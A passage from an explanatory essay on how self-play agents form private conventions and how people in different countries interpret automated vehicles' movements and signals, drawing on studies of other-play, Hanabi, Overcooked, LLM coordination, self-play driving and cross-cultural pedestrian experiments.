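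Such rules do not always emerge. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, without rewarding them for yielding at stop lines. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither reacted. No cars collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

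The Tartu cars apparently ignored the painted line and used each other's movements to decide who should go first. They had perfect information about the vehicles around them, so this result fits Pal and colleagues' finding about perception, although the two studies differ in many other ways. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not understand why a car with priority was slowing down.

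### Ten levers

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself, while in cross-play it is paired with agents that trained separately. If J(A, B) is the average score when agent A takes one role and agent B the other, the self-play score is J(A, A) and the cross-play score is the average of J(A, B) and J(B, A). A self-play score far above the cross-play score suggests that the agents depend on a private code.

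*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they both score 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing.

Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, because no other choice scores higher with a copy of themselves. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so each training run may settle on a different one. Two separately trained agents therefore match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one a stranger can identify without prior agreement. Agents trained by self-play don't learn to choose it because it is worth slightly less.

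Other-play finds this lever by changing the training partner. Whenever two copies practise together, the algorithm shuffles the labels of the nine equivalent levers for one of them. An agent that has learned to pull "lever 4" then finds that its partner's lever 4 is usually a different lever. More generally, if φ is a relabeling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, other-play looks for the strategy A that maximizes

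the average of J(A, φ(A)) over every such φ.

If the partner chooses the tenth lever with probability p, choosing it too has an expected reward of 0.9p, while choosing any other lever has an expected reward of (1 − p)/9. The tenth lever is better once p exceeds about 11%. An untrained partner that chooses uniformly at random picks it only 10% of the time, so an agent that learns in small steps could drift away from it. In Hu and colleagues' 30 training runs, however, the other-play agents settled on the tenth lever.

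Other-play removes only the ambiguity that comes from exact symmetries, which the designer has to identify in advance. It would not settle the choice between "reverse means go ahead" and "hold means go ahead" in the intersection game, even if the car and the driver shared one score. Reversing lowers the car's score and holding does not, so swapping the two actions changes the game.

Ambiguity can remain even in a symmetrical game. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), two players each choose one of two levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-play rates these strategies equally, but a player who repeats will not match one who switches.

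### Partners from outside the group

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players have to rely on a limited number of hints and on what their partner's moves imply. The maximum score is 25. The card colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffled them during training. The researchers also trained some agents to predict whether their own cards were playable, which encouraged those agents to rely on the hints' literal content.

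| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good if we test agents only with the partners they trained with. One self-play agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another self-play run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

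Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in its random starting point. Scoring well with such similarly trained agents therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand an agent.

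Movement matters more in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) made the game a standard test of cooperation between people and AI. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that self-play produces "inhuman" strategies. They also describe the paper's alternative, which is to model human players from recorded games and train an agent to work with that model.

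Training with a variety of artificial partners does not always solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained this way playing with a person who wanted to make tomato soup. The person's trips to fetch tomatoes showed their plan, but the agent ignored this cue and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had presumably given it little reason to treat a preference for tomatoes as meaningful.

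In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four kinds of agent. Only one kind, trained with partners chosen for their different conventions, led to higher scores than people got with an expert human. The people followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned just one would have suited only some of them.

Language models raise a new version of the problem because they can start a game from a written description without practising it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off with no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

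If Alice and Bob are equally likely to interpret the light in the same way or in opposite ways, using it has an expected payoff of ½(10) + ½(−10) = 0, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Several leading models still relied on the light. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither code was better, but used "on" for the cat because that seemed the usual choice. GPT-5.2 read "on" as the dog, which it called the natural convention. Some smaller models removed the wall.

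Better reasoning did not reliably help. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The models that Hayler and colleagues tested consistently removed the wall when given a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. But the same instruction discouraged them from developing a code in games that gave them time to do so.

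This matters for machines that move, because engineers can use language models to write control software. A car without a shared code also has the cautious option of stopping to wait, but that fails if the other car does the same. Some of Sisask and colleagues' cars got stuck this way when they met a car with different software while overtaking. Both cars braked, and neither did anything to clear the way.

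### Whether more practice or human data solves the problem for cars

Gigaflow, a system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in 2025, is the strongest evidence that self-play can produce good drivers. It trained a single policy to control cars, cyclists and pedestrians, without recordings of human driving. According to Sisask and colleagues, its simulated traffic covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road. Gigaflow also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three driving benchmarks, compared with 17 to 30 for the Tartu cars.

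The figure of 3 million kilometres comes from self-play, so it does not show how Gigaflow's cars would perform around people. *SHRED* (2026) points out that even the pedestrians followed the same model of vehicle motion as the cars. The benchmarks are more informative because they tested the cars in traffic that had not trained with them. But that traffic was also simulated, so it cannot show whether a person would understand what a car was about to do.

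Gigaflow's developers also guided their agents toward human customs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that they needed nine separately tuned reward terms to do so. Such terms can make cars stay in their lanes and stop at red lights, but engineers have to think of each custom and find a way to score it. The Tartu team, for example, could not work out a general rule for deciding whether a car had yielded at a stop line.

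Cars can learn customs that engineers don't know how to write down from recordings of human driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained cars by self-play but penalized them for departing from a policy that imitated people. A slow simulator limited the training to 140 million steps in 200 traffic scenes. The 2026 study used 20 billion steps and varied the amount of human data.

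Training then minimizes

self-play loss + λ × D(human policy, agent's policy),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitation policy yields 90% of the time in some situation. D is zero if the agent also yields 90% of the time, about 0.5 bits if it yields half the time, and about 2.5 bits if it yields 10% of the time.

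The penalty is especially useful when several conventions earn the same reward. In the lever game, even a few recordings of people pulling lever 4 would break the tie. The cars may have needed so little human data partly because they could learn to avoid collisions from self-play and use the recordings mainly to learn which customs people follow.

| Training method | Human driving data | Collisions the car caused around recorded traffic |
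|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% of scenes |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |

The cars trained with human data also left more space, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for cars trained by self-play alone. But they left the road slightly more often, and in the 200 hardest scenes they caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

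The recorded road users in these tests replayed their original movements whatever the car did, so a pedestrian could not misread a car that slowed down. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore measured whether a car could fit in around people, not whether people could predict what it would do. Cars trained directly against the recordings did even better in this test, causing collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, although they had never trained with road users that could respond to them.

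These results considerably weaken the worry that cars trained by self-play will inevitably drive in ways foreign to people. They provide less evidence about whether people can understand what the cars' movements signal. A car that brakes and yields like a human driver is probably easier to understand, but testing this would require people who can react to the car and, ideally, say what they expect it to do.

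### How two people build a code

People also invent arbitrary codes, but they can do it within minutes, with a partner they have just met. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 pairs who built small towers from Lego blocks. The partners sat in separate rooms wearing augmented-reality headsets. The instructor saw a virtual tower and recorded instructions for building it. The builder heard the recording, saw the instructor's moving hands and built the tower. The instructor then received a photograph of the result.

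Each pair built the same three towers four times, in different positions and orientations. The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the last, while the instructions became much shorter. In the first round, instructors began by describing individual blocks, often with gestures that imitated placing them. Near the end of these descriptions, most instructors introduced a name for the whole tower, such as "C". In later rounds, they started with the name and no longer had to explain it.

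Some of the names would have meant little to anyone else, such as "alligator" or "crocodile" for the C-shaped tower. The researchers called another tower a tree, but pairs more often called it a "T" or a "cross". In an earlier experiment with 49 pairs communicating by text, different pairs' vocabularies became less alike over time. The results for gestures were less clear. Instructors made 78 gestures that showed the shape of a whole tower, but the share of time they spent on such gestures did not change significantly. Instructors seem to have used gestures to help establish a name, and then often relied on the name alone.

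The human codes were therefore as specific to the partners who formed them as the Hanabi agents' codes were, but the human pairs developed them differently. An instructor first gave a description that any builder could follow, then attached a shorter label to it, and could see from the photograph whether the builder had understood. A self-play agent fixes its shorthand during training and then uses it with a new partner who has never had it explained.

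To join in, an agent would need to be unsure about its partner's code and learn from the partner's responses. Maeda and colleagues built a computer model that does this. It starts by assigning equal probability to all 120 ways of matching five labels with five structures. After each successful exchange, it uses Bayes' rule to favour the matches that fit. If the meaning of one label became certain, only 24 possibilities would remain. The model assumes that both partners already agree on the names of the blocks and positions, which they can use to explain everything else.

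A robot could apply the same approach to movement. It might make a wide, easily understood reach when it first works with someone, check whether the person moves out of the way, and shorten the reach as they learn to anticipate it. It would have to start again with the wide reach for each new partner. However, pointing and miming are explicit communication, so Maeda and colleagues' results do not show that people would learn a code from ordinary working movements as easily.

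The pairs also had advantages that road users lack. They knew they were working together, encountered the same three towers repeatedly and found out after every attempt whether it had succeeded. A car usually meets a pedestrian only once, for a few seconds, so it has to begin with a code the pedestrian already knows.

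## Whether learned conventions carry over to other cultures and settings

*Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a double flash of a car's lights can mean in Hungary that the driver is yielding, while in Germany it announces that the driver intends to overtake or change lanes. Suppose a German driver and a Hungarian driver approach a gap between parked vehicles that only one of them can use. If the German driver flashes to claim the gap and the Hungarian driver takes the flash as an invitation, both will drive into it.

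Drivers within a single country also disagree about what flashing headlights means. *The Official Highway Code* tells British drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there. Other uses are common enough that Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* (2021) discusses what a learner should do when a car flashes at them during a driving test. Carsales' *New study shows Aussies don't speak the same road language* (2025) reports that flashing high beams was the most confusing gesture for the 2,000 Australian drivers surveyed for the tyre maker Continental. *A wave, a honk, or a headlight flash?* (Haghani, 2025) concludes that no universal "road language" exists.

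Flashing the headlights is explicit communication, and a flash doesn't itself suggest any particular meaning, so its meaning can vary from place to place. It is less clear whether people in different places also read a car's ordinary movements differently, and whether people in one country would understand a car that learned to drive in another.

### An argument in four steps

The case for expecting trouble goes as follows:

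1. What an action conveys depends on what the observer expects.
2. Expectations differ between places and situations.
3. An agent's habits reflect the people it trained on.
4. People elsewhere will therefore misread some of its actions.

By Bayes' rule, how sure a pedestrian should be that a braking car is yielding depends partly on how often local drivers yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two cities a car is nine times as likely to brake if it is yielding as if it is not. Drivers yield to 80% of waiting pedestrians in one city and to 10% in the other. A pedestrian who knows the local habits and sees a car brake should be 97% sure that it is yielding in the first city but only 50% sure in the second, even though the braking is equally strong evidence in both. Someone who moves from the first city to the second and keeps their old expectations will be far too confident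 that a braking car will let them cross, while someone who moves the other way will hesitate in front of cars that are almost certainly yielding.

The second and third steps are factual claims that could each be true to a large or small degree. If expectations differ only slightly, the conclusion still follows, but misreadings would be rare. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how much expectations differ.

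### How much expectations differ

Dong and colleagues cover more countries than anyone else discussed here. They gathered published research, blogs and expert opinion on how drivers use lights, gestures, horns and speed. Indian drivers honk very often, partly as a social habit, while German law allows the horn only as a warning. In China, drivers on a main road commonly slow down to let cars in from a side road, even when the main-road drivers have right of way. North American drivers seldom do this.

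However, the review is weak evidence for the argument. Many entries in its tables cite no source, including all the national meanings of a double flash. It also doesn't specify whether the flash comes from the headlights or the hazard lights. The British entry, a warning that the car has a fault, fits hazard lights better. Although the title refers to implicit cues, most of the review is about explicit communication. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that scientific comparisons of lights and gestures are very rare, and call for a shared database of recordings from real roads.

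Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*. They showed 83 British and 100 Malaysian students two-second videos of an approaching car or motorcycle. Each video stopped just before the vehicle turned into a side road or continued straight, and the students judged which it would do. The indicator was correct in half the videos and wrong in the other half, so students could do well only by using the vehicle's position, speed and other features of its movement.

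The researchers measured accuracy as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of turning vehicles that a viewer expected to turn, and the false alarm rate is the share of vehicles going straight that the viewer expected to turn. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

| | Indicator correct | Indicator wrong |
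|---|---|---|
| **British students** | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| **Malaysian students** | 2.46 | 1.79 |

A viewer with no bias toward either answer would be right about 62% of the time with a d′ of 0.62 and about 81% of the time with a d′ of 1.79. A wrong indicator therefore misled the British students much more. The groups differed by 1.24 standard deviations in how much accuracy they lost, and a difference of 0.8 already counts as large.

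Local signalling habits make this difference reasonable. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier research in which Malaysian motorcyclists signalled about 40% of the time when they should have, compared with about 75% for drivers at intersections in Canada and the United States. Suppose that a vehicle is equally likely to turn or go straight, and that vehicles going straight never signal. If its indicator is off, the chance that it will turn is 20% where 75% of turning vehicles signal, and 38% where only 40% do. A driver used to reliable indicators would therefore underestimate the chance of a turn where fewer vehicles signal.

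The experiment shows that drivers from the two countries rely on different evidence, but not that they interpret the same movement differently. The British students did better than chance even when the indicator was wrong, so they could interpret movement too. Most of the students were women with at most a few years' driving experience. The main analysis averaged results across videos filmed in Britain and Malaysia, so it does not show whether people read vehicles from their own country more accurately.

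### The same merge in Germany and Britain

*Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024) tested movement more directly. In driving simulators, 32 people in Germany and 27 in the UK joined a motorway alongside another car. Later, they stayed in the slow lane while a different car joined from a slip road. In each situation, the other car sped up, kept its speed or slowed to 50 km/h. Participants then rated how cooperative the other car had been, and how critical the situation was on a scale from unnoticeable to uncontrollable.

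When the other car was joining the motorway, people in both countries rated slowing down as the most cooperative and least critical behaviour. In the British sample, the car's behaviour accounted for about 60% of the variation in ratings, after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

The German and British ratings differed when the participants themselves were joining the motorway. Germans rated the car already on the motorway as most cooperative when it slowed down. Among British participants, what that car did accounted for only 6% of the variation in how critical the situation seemed and 9% in how cooperative the car seemed, and neither effect was statistically significant.

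German and British participants also reacted differently when a joining car slowed down to pull in behind them. The German participants always went ahead, but about a third of the British participants braked so sharply that the other car ended up in front of them. If a car's model of human drivers were based only on the German participants, it would not predict this braking, and the car might keep slowing down for a driver who was also slowing down for it.

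Nationality may not be the cause, though. British slip roads usually have two lanes and run fairly straight, while German ones generally have one lane and often curve. The speed limits and simulators also differed. Some British participants tried to force their way onto the motorway from the outer lane of the slip road, so they saw little of what the other car was programmed to do. Ehrhardt and colleagues therefore analysed the two samples separately. They conclude that the differences seem small enough for automated cars to cross borders without changing how they drive. This conclusion fits the ratings of joining cars better than it fits the behaviour of the British drivers who braked.

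People's stated preferences can differ from how they rate a car they have just encountered. In a questionnaire after the simulator experiment, British participants most often said they wanted a merging car to accelerate, although they had rated slowing down as the most cooperative behaviour. Dong and colleagues' review repeats the questionnaire answers, so it reports a difference between the two countries even though their simulator ratings agree.

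### Moving a human model between Germany and Japan

Earlier cases show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on where it learned. The Berkeley planner applied a model of highway drivers at an intersection, and Hanabi agents trained through self-play failed with partners from other training runs. These cases may not predict how an agent would do in another country, because a highway and an intersection may differ more than two countries do, and the Hanabi agents had never encountered human play.

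Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in another country. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo crossed the same virtual-reality street. The cars drove at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them, and stopped only for people at a zebra crossing. The researchers trained neural networks on one country's data to predict which gap a person would accept, whether they would use the zebra crossing and what path they would take. They then tested the networks on people from both countries.

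| | People in Germany, German model | People in Germany, Japanese model | People in Japan, Japanese model | People in Japan, German model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accepted gap | 1.08 s | 1.09 s | 1.04 s | 1.05 s |
| Correct predictions of zebra crossing use | 94.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Average error in the path | 0.69 m | 0.71 m | 0.67 m | 0.95 m |

The models lost almost no accuracy when predicting gaps. For the zebra crossing, they lost about three percentage points, which made wrong predictions more than 50% more common. The German model's error in predicting paths rose by about 40% in Japan, and it doubled for people who crossed directly instead of using the zebra crossing. The Japanese model lost very little accuracy on German paths, so models can transfer better in one direction than in the other.

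The result for gaps is weaker evidence that learned conventions carry over than it seems. People in both countries accepted a median gap of 6.5 seconds, and even the models trained on local data were wrong by more than a second on average. Models this inaccurate may have learned little that is specific to one country, and so would lose little accuracy when used in the other.

This experiment tests whether a machine can predict people in another country. It doesn't test whether those people can interpret the machine, but the two are connected because a planner uses its model of humans to choose its movements. For example, where there was no zebra crossing, people in Japan waited a median of 12.7 seconds before crossing, compared with 9.5 in Germany. A car trained on the German pedestrians might infer too early that someone in Tokyo did not intend to cross, and drive on.

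### Countries that respond alike

Other experiments found much the same responses in different countries. Lau's team ran an experiment with 149 people in Germany, then repeated it with 99 people in Japan for *Investigating Implicit and Explicit Communication of Highly Automated Vehicles in Japan* (Lau, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Participants watched videos of an approaching automated car or bus that either slowed from 30 to 2 km/h or kept its speed. A light band below the windscreen was off, glowed steadily to show that the vehicle was automated, or pulsed to announce that it would yield.

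People in both countries were more willing to cross when the vehicle slowed down and when the light pulsed. Both effects were large, and somewhat larger in Germany. With the other effects set aside, the vehicle's movement accounted for 49% of the variation in willingness to cross in Japan and 63% in Germany, and the light accounted for 36% and 48%.

*Highly automated vehicles' implicitly and explicitly communicated intents to interact with pedestrians* (Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to Singapore, the Netherlands and the UK. All five national samples showed similar patterns. People were more willing to cross and felt safer when a light band announced the vehicle's intention than when the light was steady or absent. Participants from different countries differed slightly in how much they relied on the light when it contradicted the vehicle's movement, but the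 conference abstract does not give the size of this difference or of the samples.

These results count against the second step of the argument, at least in its strong form. Slowing down and a pulsing light affected people in the same direction in Germany and Japan. The two countries are far apart culturally, and earlier research describes Japanese pedestrians as more averse to risk. If expectations about vehicles varied greatly between cultures, comparing these countries would probably have shown it.

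One reason for caution is that people in some countries may be less willing to cross to begin with. Even if a slowing vehicle raises everyone's willingness by the same amount, many people in those countries may still stay on the kerb. Lau and colleagues found slightly less willingness to cross in Japan than in Germany.

The five countries are also all wealthy, and none has the mix of motorcycles and unreliable indicators that Sheppard and colleagues describe in Malaysia. The University of Leeds' *Gaps, risks, and unwritten rules of the road*, about a research project comparing Malaysia with the UK, points out that most knowledge of how drivers communicate comes from wealthy Western countries, while 90% of road accidents happen in low- and middle-income countries.

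People in different countries can also make the same dangerous mistake. The table shows how willing the Japanese participants were to cross, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Light off | Light pulsing |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slowed down** | 3.38 | 4.86 |
| **Vehicle kept its speed** | 2.12 | 3.37 |

People were as willing to cross when a vehicle showed a false light without slowing down as when it actually braked with no light. Oehl and colleagues also report potentially dangerous reliance on the light across their samples.

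### Whether braking travels better than flashing

Movements with a physical basis should carry over to other cultures more easily than arbitrary signals. A car that slows down will arrive later in any country, so braking has something close to what Grice called natural meaning, whereas the meaning of a headlight flash depends entirely on custom.

The experiments fit this idea. Slowing down encouraged people to cross in both Germany and Japan, and people in Germany and the UK preferred that a car joining a motorway slow down. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) had 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia cross in front of an automated car in virtual reality. Both groups stepped out while the car was further away if it approached slowly and braked gently than if it approached fast and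 braked hard. Neither group treated braking as a sign that the car was claiming priority.

But a physical basis does not make a movement clear in itself. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v²/2a

to stop. In two of Martín Serrano and colleagues' conditions, the car braked at the same rate, 1.8 metres per second squared. From 18 km/h, it needed about 7 metres and stopped before the crosswalk. From 30 km/h, it needed about 19 metres and stopped beyond it. A pedestrian therefore had to take speed and distance into account as well as the braking. These relationships are the same everywhere, so people can learn them in one country and use them in another.

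A pedestrian also wants to know whether the car is braking for them. They can't tell from physics alone, because the answer depends on local habits, as in the example of the two cities. In another country, early braking is therefore likely to be a reliable guide to where the car will be in two seconds, but less reliable as a sign that it will wait.

None of these experiments shows directly that physical movements carry over better. Lau and colleagues compared braking with a pulsing light, but they first explained the light to participants in tutorial videos, and they used cyan, which has no established meaning in traffic. Their results suggest that people in two countries can learn the same new code in minutes when no local meaning competes with it. That is encouraging for designers, but it doesn't show how untrained people would have interpreted the light. The evidence on headlight flashing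 consists mostly of reports of what the flash means, so we can't compare it with measured responses to braking.

In a fair test, researchers would show people in several countries an ordinary movement, such as early braking, and an arbitrary one, such as a slight swerve to the left that a car had learned to use as an invitation, without explaining either. If people's accuracy varied much more between countries for the swerve, this would suggest that ordinary movements carry over better than arbitrary ones. Researchers could also test whether learned conventions carry over by training one car among German road users and another among Japanese ones, then asking people in both countries whether each car was about to yield. This would measure misreading directly, whereas existing studies each examine only one side of the problem.

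### New settings in the same country

Expectations can also vary between situations within a country. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite earlier German research by Imbsweiler, who found that drivers considered accelerating less cooperative than yielding when it was clear who should go first, but more cooperative in complex situations. This makes sense if everyone is waiting for somebody else, because a driver who goes first ends the deadlock. A car that had learned always to yield would be a nuisance in such situations.

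Yielding differs between cities too. *From Ambiguous Intentions to Reassuring Yielding* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analysed 1,229 comments about yielding from Chinese social media. One person praised drivers in Hangzhou for giving way. Another expected cars to yield at a small Beijing intersection without traffic lights, but the car "didn't brake at all". Comments like these can't show how often drivers yield in either city, since people tend to write about what annoys or impresses them. But the Beijing comment describes the kind of mistaken expectation that the argument predicts, in a case that involved neither a foreign country nor an automated car.

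In a crowd, people respond to each other as well as to the traffic. When virtual pedestrians crossed in a risky four-second gap in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the median gap that German participants accepted fell from 6.5 seconds to 5.5, while the Japanese median stayed at 6.5. In Martín Serrano and colleagues' experiment, Spanish participants stepped out earlier alongside daring virtual pedestrians than alongside cautious ones, even when the car was not going to stop in time. Australian participants did this only when the car approached slowly and braked gently.

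These national differences are uncertain because the samples in Spain and Australia were tiny, the two laboratories used different headsets, and 60% of the participants in Australia were of Asian origin. Still, the crowd influenced some people in all four places. If a car has learned to communicate with one pedestrian at a time, one person who misreads it could therefore lead a whole group into the road.

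A sensory disability can keep a pedestrian from noticing a car's movement. A blind pedestrian cannot see a car slow down or a light band on it, and has to listen for its tyres and motor, which may be very quiet on an electric car at walking pace. A deaf pedestrian can see a car in front slow down but may miss one approaching from behind, and cannot hear a spoken message from either.

The experiments that found agreement between countries provide little evidence about such people. Sheppard and colleagues and Martín Serrano and colleagues tested only people with normal or corrected vision. In Japan, Lau and colleagues excluded 29 of their 128 participants for answering "no" to any of four questions, including whether they could see the vehicles and the light band well and whether they had noticed changes in how the vehicles moved. This was a sensible way to study how people interpret signals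 they have perceived, but a real street also includes people who fail to notice them.

### Retraining, standard displays and plain movements

One remedy is to retrain the agent on local data. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that engineers should add the new data to the old instead of starting again. A network trained on data from both countries predicted zebra crossing use correctly 95.2% of the time on average, compared with 94.1% for separate national networks. Giving the combined network each person's country as an input produced no such improvement. Combining the data also reduced the average error in predicting gaps, although the predictions for Japan became slightly worse.

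Robotaxi companies have also begun with local driving. When the American company Waymo took its cars to Tokyo in 2025, drivers from the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu first drove them manually so that Waymo could map the city and learn about its traffic. Manual driving is a good way to learn how people behave around a human-driven car, but it cannot show how they will interpret the car's movements once software is in control.

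Retraining also requires deciding which local habits a car should copy. Where drivers rarely yield, a car that imitates them will be predictable but unpleasant to encounter. Wang and Huang instead propose consistent yielding rules across cities, so a car would give way in Beijing as it does in Hangzhou. Some Beijing pedestrians would probably hesitate at first, but that is safer than stepping in front of a car that will not stop. Copying local habits makes most sense where the alternatives are equally safe, as with how long to pause before taking a turn at a junction.

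Another remedy is to standardize external displays. Oehl and colleagues call for universal guidelines for light bands. *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, Wesseling's doctoral thesis (2025), recommends common hardware with software that adapts the message to each region. In Wesseling's virtual-reality experiments in Germany and China, symbols based on familiar traffic signs and road markings were widely accepted in both countries. Pedestrians preferred the signs and drivers preferred the markings, so the best message depended on the person's role as well as their nationality.

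A common standard would help travellers, because regional messages could confuse them. Although a car can detect that it has crossed a border, it cannot detect where a pedestrian learned to cross the road. But standardizing a signal that people already use is difficult. The Highway Code gives the headlight flash a single meaning, yet a driver who sees a flash still has to guess what the other driver wants. A new light that only automated vehicles use avoids this problem because engineers can make every vehicle follow the rule, although the light would still have to match the car's movements.

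Engineers could instead restrict agents to movements that people understand widely, such as slowing early and stopping well short of a crossing. One way to do this is to score each movement under several human models and choose the one with the best result in its worst case:

the u that maximizes the lowest value of R(u, h_k(u)) over all k,

where h_k(u) is the response that model k predicts to movement u. Suppose that creeping forward scores 10 if drivers react as they do in the city where the car trained, but −5 if they react as they do in another city. Slowing early scores 6 in the first city and 5 in the second. A planner that knows only the first city will creep forward, while one that guards against both possibilities will slow down.

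This remedy requires no display and works for visitors as well as residents, provided the models cover the ways people actually respond. However, it makes the car more hesitant and offers no good way to claim priority. It is still the best place to start for yielding to pedestrians, because it depends least on what people have learned. Local data can then improve the timing, and a display can help when the car's movement leaves people unsure.

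Some situations may have no movement that most people understand, and companies can keep the machine out of them. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, an automated system that German authorities approved in 2021 for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. It does not operate on slip roads, so the human driver has to merge. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to merge by itself or avoid the motorway.
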